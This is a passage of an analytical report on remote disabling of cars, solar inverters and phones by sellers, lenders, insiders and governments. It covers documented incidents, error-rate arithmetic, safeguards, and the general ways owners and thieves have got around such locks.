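Porsche already knew that its alarm units could stop a car by mistake. Its *Eliminating Symptoms in Body Interior* (2020), a bulletin for US workshops that replaced one from 2018, attributes no-start complaints to the unit's limited communication with the rest of the car. Its *Complaint* (2020) describes cars in which vibration had permanently activated the immobiliser, even though the tracking service wasn't active. Its *Engine Will Not Start* (2023) attributes this to some versions of the software, which could wrongly register vibration as theft. Its *Various Vehicles with 3G VTS* (2022) describes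 another malfunction that left the engine blocked in cars from 2013 to 2019 until a workshop intervened.

Faults of this kind would normally affect one car at a time, so they don't explain why hundreds stopped within days. Something the cars had in common, such as a satellite signal, a mobile network or a server, presumably changed in late November. In *Remember Jeep?*, de Wet (2025) considers jamming of satellite signals the probable cause. But jamming was already common in Russia, so it doesn't explain the date by itself. Ynetnews cites other, unnamed experts who think it more likely that regional servers had failed for lack of maintenance.

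A Rolf representative also said somebody might have done this deliberately, but no evidence of that has emerged, and the known defects make an accident more likely. Rolf had seen similar but much rarer problems in Mercedes cars, which fits an outside cause such as jamming better than an act by Porsche. De Wet did not expect a post-mortem because of the sanctions on Russia, and no finding about the cause seems to have been published since.

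Whatever broke the connection, the cars stopped because of how the alarm responded. Ynetnews contrasts the VTS with the tracking systems common in Israel, which also has a lot of jamming. Most of those systems alert an operations centre when they detect jamming but, largely for safety reasons, don't stop the engine just because the signal is lost. Leaving the engine running gives a thief with a jammer a better chance of driving away. Porsche itself designed its paid online services so that losing them doesn't stop the car. According to Porsche's *Why are some online features unavailable in my car?*, a car whose SIM connection Porsche has suspended "remains fully functional at all times".

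### Can a lender stop a moving car?

In 2012 a borrower named T. Candice Smith was on her way to work on a Las Vegas freeway when, by her account, the steering wheel froze and the car shut off. She and a friend pushed it to the shoulder, where she heard her lender's starter-interrupt device chirping. Weil's *Auto Controllers* reports that the lender insisted the device could only prevent a car from starting, but disabled her car at least four more times, once while she was driving. The lender also took her to court over payments it had received but not credited to her account. The next year Smith testified to a committee of the Nevada legislature, and national newspapers reported her story.

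Tom Hudson, the industry lawyer, replied in Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015) that the press had repeated one woman's allegation until people took it as fact. He wrote that there was not "a single verified instance" of a creditor using the device to stop a moving vehicle.

Hudson is right that a correctly wired device can't stop a running engine, which no longer needs the starter. But engines also stall, and a driver whose starter circuit is cut can't restart, so a stall that would normally last a few seconds leaves her stationary in traffic. Weil points out that dealers who skip credit checks tend to sell poor cars, which makes stalls more likely. A bad installation could be worse, because if the installer mistakenly puts the relay in the ignition or fuel-pump circuit, the lender's command will stop a running engine. Early devices had a voltage monitor that was supposed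 to ensure the car wasn't moving before the computer switched off the starter, so their designer evidently thought about the danger.

Smith's account is plausible, but it doesn't establish that her lender's command stopped the engine. Power steering in many cars depends on the engine, and the wheel becomes very heavy without it, so her frozen steering wheel fits an engine that had stopped for any reason. That it happened twice suggests bad wiring or an engine prone to stalling. An inspection of the device or a log of the lender's commands might have shown which, but neither seems to be public. Borrowers don't have access to the log, so the lack of a verified case may partly reflect a lack of investigation.

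The trade's argument also applies only to devices in the starter circuit. Porsche's VTS can cut off the fuel, and Russian drivers reported sudden engine shutdowns as well as cars that wouldn't start. The reports don't establish that any of the cars were moving at speed when their engines shut down.

Lenders can also disable a parked car at a bad time. Hudson says that creditors usually disable cars in the early hours, when the borrower is probably asleep, and that a mother who has to take a sick child to hospital at night need only phone to get the car working again. Some USASF customers finished overnight shifts to find their cars disabled and the customer line closed. Lenders could avoid some of these problems by disabling cars only during office hours and keeping a phone line open at all times for emergency codes.

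### When most of the disabled machines are the wrong ones

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still disable more wrong machines than right ones if there are few proper targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller has 1,000,000 machines in use and that 1,000 of them are stolen. Its system catches 95 percent of the stolen machines and wrongly picks out 0.1 percent of the rest:

- stolen machines disabled: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
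- honest owners' machines disabled: 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

An honest owner's risk is only one in a thousand, yet 51 percent of the disabled machines belong to honest owners.

Suppose the seller checks each case a second time before it sends the command, perhaps by calling the registered owner. The second check clears 90 percent of the honest owners but also wrongly clears 5 percent of the thieves. That leaves about 903 stolen machines and 100 that belong to honest owners, so the share of commands that stop the wrong machine falls to 10 percent.

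The improvement depends on the second check using different information from the first. Suppose about half of the 999 mistakes come from errors in the ownership record, and the second checker relies on the same record. The checker will confirm all of those 500 or so mistakes, plus about 50 of the others.

| Procedure | Stolen machines disabled | Honest owners' machines disabled | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
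| One check | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| Second check with separate information | 903 | 100 | 10% |
| Second check that repeats half the errors | 903 | 550 | 38% |

USASF's warning beeps could have worked as a second check, since a borrower who had paid could hear them and call. The company sent about nine false warnings for every wrongful disabling. If every wrongful disabling followed a false warning, roughly 90 percent of the false warnings did not lead to one. Some presumably stopped because the payment finally registered, not because anyone called. Relying on customers to catch errors this way also harms them. By the court's figures, the false beeps did more than five times as much total harm as the wrongful disablings.

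A second check also takes time, which a lender can usually afford but a seller pursuing a thief may not.

The share of mistakes also depends heavily on how common the proper targets are. If the same single check is run on the same 1,000,000 machines, but the targets are 100,000 borrowers who are behind on their loans, the system disables 95,000 machines correctly and 900 by mistake. Mistakes are then less than 1 percent of the machines it disables. A lender could truthfully advertise that figure even though it had locked out almost as many honest people as the seller looking for thieves did.

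These numbers are for one round of checks, but an expiring authorisation repeats the check at every renewal. With monthly renewals and a 0.1 percent chance of error at each one, the seller of the 1,000,000 machines would wrongly stop honest owners' machines about 12,000 times a year.

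## Who can misuse the power to disable?

USASF at least meant to lock out only borrowers who were behind on their loans. Others have used disabling systems, or could use them, against owners who owe them nothing. There are documented cases involving former employees with grudges and sellers in disputes with their distributors. Hackers or governments may want to cause a blackout, but most of the evidence about them concerns what they could do.

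### The inverters that stopped in November 2024

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. A house that depends on its own panels and batteries loses power when its inverter stops. In mid-November 2024, inverters made by Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, stopped working for some American owners. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a photograph of a message on one inverter's screen. According to the message, the inverter was not allowed in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, and owners in each country should get in touch with a named contact.

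The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters that Deye makes for it. BornCity reports that Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other companies imported Deye's own-brand inverters anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court to enforce its rights. The inverters that stopped were among these unauthorised imports.

The message seemed to direct American owners to Sol-Ark for help. But according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Sol-Ark said that it had "no control over Deye's actions" and could not provide warranty or service for these inverters. It offered the affected households equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. Sol-Ark could therefore gain customers from the shut-off, but this doesn't show that it asked for the shut-off.

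Deye told heise online that it had not controlled the inverters remotely and that only "a few inverters" had displayed the message. It said each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised to run and automatically displays the message if the check fails. Deye said it had built in this check because inverters without UL certification, a US safety approval, could be dangerous. Its contracts forbid distributors to sell uncertified inverters in the United States.

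This may explain how the inverters stopped, but not why they stopped in the same week. Their owners had been using them until then, so if the check ran regularly, something must have changed in mid-November. Deye might have edited a list on its server, sent out new software or programmed a date in advance. Someone would have had to decide to do any of these, so only the shutdown itself can have been automatic.

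The safety explanation is also doubtful, because the lack of certification did not make the inverters more dangerous in November than they had been in October. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said in a statement on 19 November that the messages on the inverters referred to exclusivity agreements. A safety warning would not need to mention such agreements, though Deye may still have had real concerns about certification.

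In effect, Deye denied using a command lock and described an expiring authorisation instead. The household would hardly notice the difference, because under either design Deye decides which inverters may run, the power goes off without notice, and the owner has to ask Deye or a dealer to restore it. The automatic check may be worse for the owner, because no employee has to look at the case before the inverter stops. The design matters more if the inverter has no internet connection. BornCity understood from Sol-Ark's statement that offline Deye inverters would keep working. If so, the check failed open.

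Deye also said that all the affected inverters were in the United States. BornCity reports shutdowns in the United Kingdom and Pakistan too, but its evidence is the list on the screen of countries where Deye didn't allow the inverters, which doesn't show that any stopped there. Owners' posts are better evidence against Deye's statement. Some came from Canada and Panama, and a German reader with a house in Costa Rica commented that a European-model inverter there had shut down as well. The reader described 16 days without power, running water or a working toilet, until Deye supplied a code. Nobody seems to have checked this account. If it is accurate, either Deye's list was longer than the one in the photograph or the check stopped an inverter by mistake.

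Deye's complaint was against distributors that had broken their contracts. It could have sued them or stopped supplying them, but instead households lost their electricity. Some may not have known that their inverter was an unauthorised import. In the electricians' forum thread *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, the installer solarken passed on reports of buyers who thought they had bought Sol-Ark inverters from American distributors. These reports are second-hand, but plausible because the same manufacturer makes both brands. Deye (2025) has since published warranty terms that exclude hybrid inverters in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico and Mexico. That gives buyers some notice, but the lack of a warranty wouldn't lead them to expect the inverter to stop working.

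Whatever happened in November, Deye can change its inverters remotely. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that some small German systems stopped feeding in electricity after an automatic update. The update seems to have mainly affected owners who hadn't connected an external relay box, which made up for a safety relay that German rules require and Deye had left out. Deye had a much better safety argument here, because it was correcting a real defect, though one it had caused. But the update also reached owners who had blocked a particular internet address in their firewalls, so even people who had tried to restrict Deye's access couldn't be sure they had succeeded.

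EG4 and its partner Luxpowertek responded to the November shut-offs by promising not to use "unauthorized software or codes to disable hardware sold through our channels". Deye could have made the same promise and still stopped all the inverters, because it presumably regarded its own check as authorised, and the inverters had reached buyers through other companies' channels.

### A fired employee in Texas

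According to the police, a 20-year-old man fired by Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, used its starter-interrupt system against more than 100 of its customers in 2010. He logged in with a former colleague's password, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010), an Associated Press report. iTnews' *Employee’s online attack immobilises almost 100 cars*, which relies on a local television station, puts the number of disabled cars at over 80. Both figures could be right if he sounded the horns on some of the cars without disabling them.

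In mid-February, staff first noticed that somebody had been renaming customers in the business records, which now listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 car. Soon customers were calling because their cars wouldn't start or their horns kept honking, and some disconnected the battery to silence them. The dealership thought at first that the cars had mechanical faults. Employees then found that someone had ordered $130,000 worth of parts and equipment from the maker of the devices. The police traced the sabotage to the man's computer and arrested him on 17 March for felony breach of computer security. By then customers had missed work, lost pay and called tow trucks.

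The attack required no technical skill, because a single stolen password was enough to disable all the cars. The dealership's controller, Jeremy Norton, believed the man had thought of it as a harmless prank. Although the attack was conspicuous, involving more than 100 cars and the name of a dead rapper, the dealership took some time to realise that the cars weren't breaking down by themselves.

A current employee who wanted to harm one borrower would be much harder to catch. A debt collector already has a password and a good reason to use the system, and could disable one car and record a late payment as the reason. At a company like USASF, which wrongly disabled about three cars a day, nobody would have had much reason to investigate one more. The Texas case came to light only because the attack was so large, so it is probably a poor guide to how often employees misuse these systems.

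### What an outsider could do

An outsider would first have to break in, which security researchers have repeatedly shown is possible. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed they could shut off the engine of a Jeep Cherokee from a computer more than a mile away. They had bought the car for their research and warned the manufacturer, which prepared a software update to block the attack.

Attackers may also be able to use anti-theft equipment that the owner has forgotten or never knew about. Hughes (2026), in *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking*, describes a security system that used-car dealers often install, which can lie dormant until a hacker activates it to get into the car. Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking*, reports a Bluetooth weakness affecting 2.2 million cars. Bluetooth has a short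 range, so an attacker would have to be near each car and could not stop them all at once.

A company's online platform has no such limit. Solarman, a Chinese company, runs one of the largest platforms for monitoring and managing solar equipment, and Deye apparently used it until 2024. That year the security company Bitdefender found flaws in both companies' platforms. *60 Hurts per Second* reports that Bitdefender's researchers could get into every account, including those that installers use to control devices. An attacker could have changed the voltage or frequency settings on enough inverters to take down parts of the grid. The companies have since fixed the flaws.

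The platform served more than 10 million devices in systems with about 195 gigawatts of solar power, a fifth of the world's total. Americans use roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 460 gigawatts on average, and solar panels produce nothing at night, so Bitdefender overstates when it calls this enough to run the United States. But an attacker could cause outages by shutting off far less than 195 gigawatts. A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and if supply suddenly falls short, parts of it disconnect to protect the rest.

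Other platforms have weaknesses too. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) cites a Dutch government inspectorate that examined nine inverters. None met the security requirements, and attackers could have disabled them remotely. EG4 had promised not to disable its customers' inverters, but that promise could not cover hackers. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns in its advisory *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)* that attackers could install malicious firmware on several of the company's models and take control of them.

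AI may make such attacks easier. In pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026), a researcher estimates that compromising inverters from the manufacturer AP Systems took him an hour with AI and would have taken three days without it. An attacker with that access could have shut down large numbers of inverters at once. The time saving is one person's estimate for one manufacturer's products, and defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. But the manufacturer then has to fix every installed inverter, which may take much longer than finding the flaw.

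These findings show what an attacker could have done, but none describes criminals shutting down a fleet of other people's machines. Still, people were relying on the platforms and units while they had these weaknesses, and an attacker would have gained whatever power the seller or installer had. Nvidia has objected to kill switches in its chips partly because of this risk.

### What a government could do

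A government can disable machines without breaking in by giving orders to a company that already has access. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, and Chinese factories make most of the world's inverters. Experts said in a Reuters report, carried by TechCentral in May 2025, that control over just 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. The European Solar Manufacturing Council estimates that more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity depends on Chinese-made inverters, so an attacker would need to control at most about 2 percent of it. The council has an interest in the matter because its members compete with Chinese manufacturers.

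Two unnamed people also told Reuters that US experts had found communication devices inside some Chinese inverters that were not listed in the product documents. One of them said the same of batteries. Utilities typically install firewalls to stop their inverters from communicating directly with China, and a hidden radio could bypass them. But the two people did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and pv magazine could not verify the story. The US energy department said that undisclosed functions "may not have malicious intent". For example, a manufacturer might use one circuit board in several products without documenting the parts that a particular model doesn't need.

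Utility Dive treats the November 2024 stoppage as an example of the same danger and writes that the inverters "were disabled from China", which Deye denies. Even if the order came from China, there is no sign that the Chinese government gave it. The owners were also told whom to contact, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. Ruter's tests of the Yutong buses likewise showed only that the manufacturer had access, not that it had ever stopped a bus.

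The closest thing to a documented use of this power by a government is the speed limits on Ukraine's Starshield terminals in October 2026. Whether the White House ordered them is disputed. If it did, the United States acted through the supplier to restrict equipment that a friendly country was using in a war.

The United States has nevertheless concentrated on foreign manufacturers. In late July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises communications equipment, added networked foreign-made inverters to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. The law firm Steptoe explains that listed equipment can't receive a new authorisation, which can keep new models off the US market. According to SunSpec Alliance's *What Manufacturers Need to Know Now* (2026), the official reasons include the risk of large-scale shutdowns and malicious updates.

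The restriction covers every foreign country. An inverter generally counts as domestic only if it is made in a US factory and US components make up at least 65 percent of its component cost. This is a poor test of who can stop an inverter, because a company could build one in Ohio and update it from a server abroad. By contrast, Sol-Ark's inverters contain Deye's hardware and software, but Sol-Ark says it manages and updates them through its own platform.

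Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but must disclose where the software comes from and who is responsible for updating it. Those facts are more relevant to the danger than the place of manufacture, but SunSpec Alliance points out that the FCC hasn't explained how much weight each will get. Blocking new models also doesn't affect the inverters already on American roofs, whose manufacturers keep whatever access they have.

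Earlier in 2026, the European Union took the milder step of barring its funds from supporting energy projects with Chinese-made inverters, without banning the inverters, according to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026). The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that the restriction could affect nearly 14 percent of EU solar demand through 2030.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

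After the attack in Austin, Texas Auto Center reset all its passwords and deactivated the disabling system, according to iTnews. A lender that wants to keep using such a system could instead require two people to approve each command. Under that rule, the former employee would have needed a second password, though this might not have stopped him if colleagues knew each other's passwords.

A daily limit on disabling commands would probably have helped more. If a dealership normally disables five cars a day and its system allows at most ten, disabling more than 100 cars would take at least 11 days. If customers' calls had exposed the attack on the second day, it would have affected at most 20 cars.

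Limits could also work on a much larger scale. If a typical home inverter supplies 5 kilowatts, an attacker would need to stop 600,000 of them to remove 3 gigawatts. With a limit of 10,000 stop commands a day, that would take 60 days. But the limit has to cover software updates too, because companies often send the same update to all their devices, and a malicious update could stop them all at once. A company with 10 million inverters could send each update to 1 percent of them first and wait a few days. A bad update would then remove at most half a gigawatt before anyone noticed.

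Logs are useful mainly after the damage is done. The police in Austin could trace the sabotage to a particular computer, but the cars had already stopped. SunSpec Alliance recommends logs of system changes and unauthorised access attempts, along with different levels of access for different users. It rates its standards' protection against unauthorised shutdown as strong, provided that somebody evaluates all the remote connections, but an evaluation could miss a hidden radio. The alliance also runs the certification programme, so its rating is not independent evidence.

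Notifying owners in advance could expose misuse before a machine stops, just as it can expose a lender's mistakes. A text message a day ahead might have exposed the attack in Austin while the cars still ran. A month's notice from Deye would have given households time to buy another inverter or dispute the shut-off. But when a machine is stolen, any delay helps the thief, so a seller that uses one system for debts and thefts will want to skip the notice for stolen machines. An employee with a grudge could then avoid the notice by reporting a car as stolen.

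Most of these measures do little to prevent misuse by the company that runs the system, or by a government that can give it orders. Deye could have had two managers approve its shut-off, logged every step and raised any limit that would have blocked it. Restraining the seller would require somebody outside the company to hold part of the power. For example, a machine could be designed to stop only if a regulator had also signed the command. This would work only if the seller couldn't remove the requirement in a later update.

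There seem to be no published figures on how much any of these safeguards reduces misuse. NIST's *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters* (2024), a US government guide, has guidelines for owners and installers as well as recommendations for manufacturers, so some of the protection is up to the household. Owners can keep the machine offline. One poster in the electricians' forum thread thought all their Sol-Ark customers did so, because they didn't seem interested in the internet connection. An owner who does this gives up remote monitoring and automatic updates, including security fixes.

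## How do owners and thieves get round it?

Keeping a machine offline is often the easiest way round a remote lock. Deye inverters without an internet connection reportedly kept working in November 2024. But a machine that needs a new permission every month will eventually stop working if it stays offline. Whether a workaround succeeds depends on how the seller disables the machine and which part of the system the owner or thief attacks.

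| Countermeasure | Command lock | Expiring authorisation | Service withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the channel | Works if done before the command arrives | Fails once the last permission runs out | No use, because the service has already ended |
| Bypass the component that stops the machine | Works if that component is separate from the rest | Same | Usually there is no such component |
| Replace the controller, the computer that runs the machine | Works if the other parts accept the new one | Same | Works only if the new one doesn't need the service |
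| Change the seller's record | Works, because nobody sends the command | Works, because permissions keep coming | Works, because the service continues |
| Alter the firmware | Works if the machine will run the altered version | Same | Works only if the machine can do without the service or use another |

Thieves and owners can also get round all three designs without making the locked machine work. A thief can sell it for parts, and an owner can buy a replacement from another seller.

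### Cutting the channel

A command lock fails open, so a thief who disconnects the antenna before the command arrives can keep using the machine. If the machine instead needs an authorisation that expires, it fails closed, and a thief who disconnects the antenna can use it only until the last authorisation runs out. With the alarms in the Russian Porsches, disconnecting the antenna would not have gained a thief any time.

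Sellers can combine a remote shut-off with monthly codes. CBS News described starter-interrupt devices that use both, so a borrower who blocks the signal avoids the shut-off but still needs next month's code to start the car.

Blocking the signal can also hide a car from a lender who wants to repossess it. According to a trade article cited by Atta-Krah, GPS can't find a car at the bottom of a parking garage. But the driver has to come out eventually, and many tracking packages keep a list of the places the car visits most. According to The Truth About Cars, vendors advertise this list as a way to find the car even after someone has disabled the tracker.

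### Removing a starter-interrupt device

The device is a separate box, and the installer has to cut the starter wire to fit it. If someone pulls the box out, the car won't start until somebody repairs the wire. A mechanic can do this easily, so lenders rely mainly on hiding the box, usually under the dashboard, and on a loan clause that forbids tampering.

A borrower who removes a starter interrupt device may keep the use of the car for a few weeks but lose the loan. A mechanic on the advice site YourMechanic, answering *Trying to disable my starter interrupt device put on by dealerships*, warned that if the contract clearly disclosed the device, the lender would probably demand the whole balance or declare a default. This is one mechanic's opinion, but lenders would have little reason to write a clause allowing this if they never meant to use it.

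Some people remove a device after they have paid off the car loan. Most of the dealers the former installer worked with took it out for free at that point, but others tried to charge.

Nobody seems to have published how often borrowers remove the devices. Lenders may not know either, since most of the installer's dealers looked at the tracking data only when a customer fell behind.

Tamper alerts are meant to tell the seller promptly that someone has interfered with the device. PassTime advertises tow and tamper detection for its *Select GPS Starter Interrupt Device*, which can also disable the car remotely. A tracker that runs only on the car's battery can't report its own removal, because unplugging it cuts its power. Bouncie, which sells trackers to ordinary drivers, tells customers that the alert arrives only when someone plugs the tracker back in.

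A patent, *Methods and systems related to remote tamper detection*, deals with the loss of the car's power by adding a supercapacitor, a component that stores a small electric charge. It runs the device for perhaps three or four seconds. To save power, the device can switch off its GPS receiver and the part that disables the car, and send the lender the last location in its memory. The device can then no longer stop the car, but an agent can start searching from that location.

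The patent also deals with false alarms. If someone cuts the wire, the voltage falls from about 12 volts to zero at once, whereas a battery that is going flat loses voltage gradually. A mechanic disconnecting the battery can look like tampering at first, so the system also checks how long the power stays off. Ten seconds is probably an electrical fault and a couple of hours may be a repair, but a longer gap makes tampering more likely. These are rules of thumb, and the patent gives no error rate. A lender that treats every alert as a default would presumably repossess some cars whose owners had only replaced a battery.

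### What the Berlin researchers unlocked

A starter relay is easy to bypass because it sits outside the car's computers. Tesla's paid features are harder to unlock, because the lock is a setting in the car's configuration record and the computers check one another's software. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) got past those checks by working directly on one of the car's computers.

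When Tesla's infotainment computer starts, each piece of software checks the next before running it, and the first check happens inside an AMD chip. A team briefly disturbed the chip's power supply during that check, so the chip accepted software it should have rejected. The team could then run their own commands on the computer and change a setting to turn on the rear seat heaters. They needed a soldering iron and about $100 of electronics, according to HKCERT's *Tesla infotainment jailbreak unlocks paid features, extracts secrets*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Tesla charged $300 for the heaters.

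The attack has to be repeated every time the infotainment computer starts from scratch, though the new heater setting survives a normal restart. Tesla told the team it was relieved that the attack did not give them permanent control.

No software update can repair the flaw in the AMD chip, but Tesla had already protected the heaters in a 2022 software release, which made the heater setting one of those that need Tesla's digital signature. A separate computer, the gateway, checks the signature. An owner who controls the infotainment computer would therefore now also need a flaw in the gateway to turn on the heaters or any other locked feature.

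The Washington Times listed self-driving among the features drivers could get free, but Werling told reporters this was false. The team had demonstrated unlocking only the heaters, on an old software version.

The other result may matter more to Tesla. The team extracted the secret credentials that identify a car to Tesla's servers, which the company uses to send updates and to authorise or withdraw services. Someone who copied the credentials to another car could pass it off as the original. GitLab's *Tesla Fleet Telemetry allows spoofing telemetry for arbitrary vehicles* describes a related flaw, which let someone with credentials from one compromised car send data in the name of any other. A seller that used such data to decide which machines to disable could stop the wrong ones, though the flaw would not have unlocked a paid feature.

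Plug-in devices costing €500 were a simpler way to unlock Full Self-Driving, but the cars stayed connected to Tesla, so the company could find the devices and remove the feature. A bypass that leaves the machine connected to its seller may work only until the seller looks for it.

### Changing the seller's record

The largest bypasses for which there are figures involved almost no work on the machines. US phone carriers used to lock phones sold on instalments so that the phones worked only on the carrier's network. The carriers installed these locks before sale, so this was not remote disabling, but the carrier's records determined whether a phone stayed locked.

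In 2012 Muhammad Fahd began bribing staff at an AT&T call centre near Seattle to unlock phones for customers who did not qualify. When AT&T introduced a stricter system in 2013, he hired a programmer to write malicious software for it, which the staff installed, letting him unlock phones from Pakistan. AT&T counted 1,900,033 phones unlocked in the scheme and lost $201 million in unfinished payments, or about $106 a phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*.

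Fahd paid his accomplices more than $1 million, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. That is a little over 50 cents a phone, not counting the programmer's fee. Fahd received 12 years in prison.

Argishti Khudaverdyan, who co-owned a T-Mobile shop in Los Angeles for a few months, did much the same without bribes. He tricked T-Mobile employees into giving away their passwords and used more than 50 people's logins. According to the IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022), he also removed the blocks that carriers place on lost and stolen phones, which are a form of remote disabling. He made more than $25 million from hundreds of thousands of phones, or roughly $28 to $125 each if there were between 200,000 and 900,000 of them.

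A false record in the seller's system defeats every design, because the system then treats the machine as legitimate. Russia allegedly used the same method to get round service withdrawal, by recruiting Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals. Better locks on the phones would not have stopped either phone scheme, but a daily limit on unlockings per employee might have, since 1.9 million unlockings over seven years is nearly 750 a day.

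### Locked phones and their parts

Apple's Activation Lock ties a phone to its owner's account, and nobody else can set the phone up without that account's password. The owner, not the seller, controls the lock, so it falls outside this report's definition of remote disabling. But thieves have faced it since 2013, and the trade in stolen iPhones is the best evidence of what happens to machines that thieves can't use.

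Robert Taylor, an American engineer, had his iPhone stolen. It reported no location for a long time, then appeared in Hong Kong (Taylor, 2026, *ActivationLockException*). Somebody began messaging him, asking him to remove the phone from his account. He refused, and the phone moved on to Shenzhen, the electronics centre across the border in China.

His experience fits a pattern that the Financial Times traced to one building in Shenzhen, as summarised in heise online's *House of stolen iPhones*. Unlocked phones fetch the most, but dealers can still sell the components of locked ones. Owners also often receive messages that try to blackmail them into releasing the phone. This is another way to change the record, since the owner is the one person who can legitimately do it. The thief only has to send a few text messages, and the method works even if only some owners give in.

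If the owner refuses, the phone still has some value. Apple (2025) acknowledges that a stolen phone that can't be reactivated "will most likely be stripped for parts". Apple told the UK Parliament that it responded in 2024 by extending Activation Lock to certain components. On the iPhone 15 and later, these include the display, the battery and the Face ID sensor. If a repairer fits one from a locked phone, the customer gets a warning and the part may not work properly. Older phones and other parts remain easier to sell, and a customer who wants a cheap screen may ignore the warning.

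So the lock did not end the trade in stolen phones. London's Metropolitan Police say one network smuggled up to 40,000 of them to China in 2024 and 2025, about 40 percent of all phones stolen in London in that period. Advertisements offered thieves up to £380 for a single iPhone (Carey, 2026, *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’*). Buyers probably would not pay that much for phones they expected to break up for parts.

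One explanation is that some buyers could unlock the phones. 9to5Mac reports that thieves had software that reset stolen iPhones to factory condition, so dealers abroad could sell them as new. In June 2026 the police announced that Apple had changed its security worldwide, and Apple believed it had blocked the software.

The early figures are encouraging but rough. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations fell by 60 percent. 9to5Mac reports that the vast majority of phones stolen in London in recent weeks had not been reset. But phones can take months to reach a dealer who will try to unlock them, as Taylor's apparently did, so a count after a few weeks will miss some that thieves reactivate later.

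It is too early to credit the change with reducing theft. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* reports 14,000 fewer phone thefts in the year to May 2026, a fall of 18 percent. But that whole year came before the announcement, and the police were also arresting hundreds of suspected thieves. Vehicle crime in London, which a phone lock can't affect, also fell, by 13.9 percent in the financial year to spring 2026.

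### When is a bypass worth paying for?

The software that reset iPhones was valuable because thieves could reuse it. If somebody has to repeat a bypass on each machine, at a cost of *c* each time, unlocking *N* machines costs *N* × *c*. A reusable bypass costs a fixed amount *F* to develop and almost nothing to copy, so it is cheaper once *N* is larger than *F*/*c*. Either way, a thief will pay only if unlocking a machine adds more to its price than the bypass costs per machine.

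With invented numbers, a harvester and a phone might compare as follows:

| | Harvester | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Price in working order | $300,000 | $500 |
| Price for parts | $100,000 | $150 |
| Gain from unlocking | $200,000 | $350 |
| Bypass repeated on each machine | $20,000 | $400 |
| Reusable bypass, paid for once | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A thief with one harvester would pay a specialist $20,000 to unlock it, so it is unsurprising that the Melitopol looters reportedly found consultants. Hiring the specialist for 20 harvesters costs $400,000, still much less than developing a reusable bypass. The reusable bypass becomes cheaper only above 50 machines.

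Hiring the specialist for one phone costs $50 more than the thief would gain, so a thief with one phone sells it for parts. But a smuggler with 40,000 phones can buy the reusable bypass for $1 million, or $25 a phone. The smuggler gains $350 on each phone before that cost, and so recovers the $1 million after 2,858 phones. A lock on a cheap, common machine therefore has to withstand well-funded attackers, even though no single machine is worth much effort.

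The manufacturer can make this investment riskier by finding and blocking the bypass quickly. If it does so after the smuggler has unlocked 1,000 phones, the smuggler has spent $1 million to gain $350,000. Blocking works well for phones, which have to contact the manufacturer during setup, but less well for a harvester with altered firmware and no antenna, because no update will reach it.

Locking the parts can also lead thieves to unlock phones instead of selling them for parts. Suppose it cuts the price of a phone's parts from $150 to $50. Unlocking the phone now adds $450 to what the thief can get for it, so the specialist's $400 bypass becomes worth paying for. The thief is still worse off, making $100 a phone instead of $150.

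An owner makes a different calculation, because the owner wants to use the machine and can buy another. A farmer should pay no more for a bypass than the cost of replacing or renting the harvester, plus the value of any crop that would spoil in the meantime. Households with disabled Deye inverters could buy an equivalent from Sol-Ark at a discount, so an unofficial repair was worth less to them. Russia's switch from Starlink to its own satellites shows how expensive a replacement can be when there are few suppliers. It is cheaper to avoid the problem when buying the machine. A bus company, for example, could order buses that can't receive remote updates.

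### Publicity, complaint and lawsuit

Honest owners can also ask the seller to reverse the decision, which is much safer than tampering and sometimes works quickly if the case gets enough publicity. Tesla restored Alec's driver-assistance features, the 90-kilowatt-hour battery and Erine Erickson's fast charging after reporters or social media took up their cases.

Those three owners are probably not typical. Reporters choose striking cases, and a seller can end the bad publicity by correcting one car's record without changing its policy. There were far more USASF customers whose cars wouldn't start, and most of them could only phone the company.

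A borrower who really is behind on payments has less to complain about and usually gets less by complaining. In August 2011 a Missouri woman named Ward, two weeks late with a payment, found that her car wouldn't start when she left work, about 25 miles from home. After she begged, the lender let her drive home and then shut the car off again, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2013). In November the lender disabled the car while she was out shopping with her family, and wouldn't release it until she had paid. It disabled the car again in December, and her husband had to collect her from work.

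The FTC, a US consumer protection agency, tells borrowers with questions about these devices to contact their state's attorney general. That may help change a lender's practices, but it won't quickly restart a car the lender has disabled.

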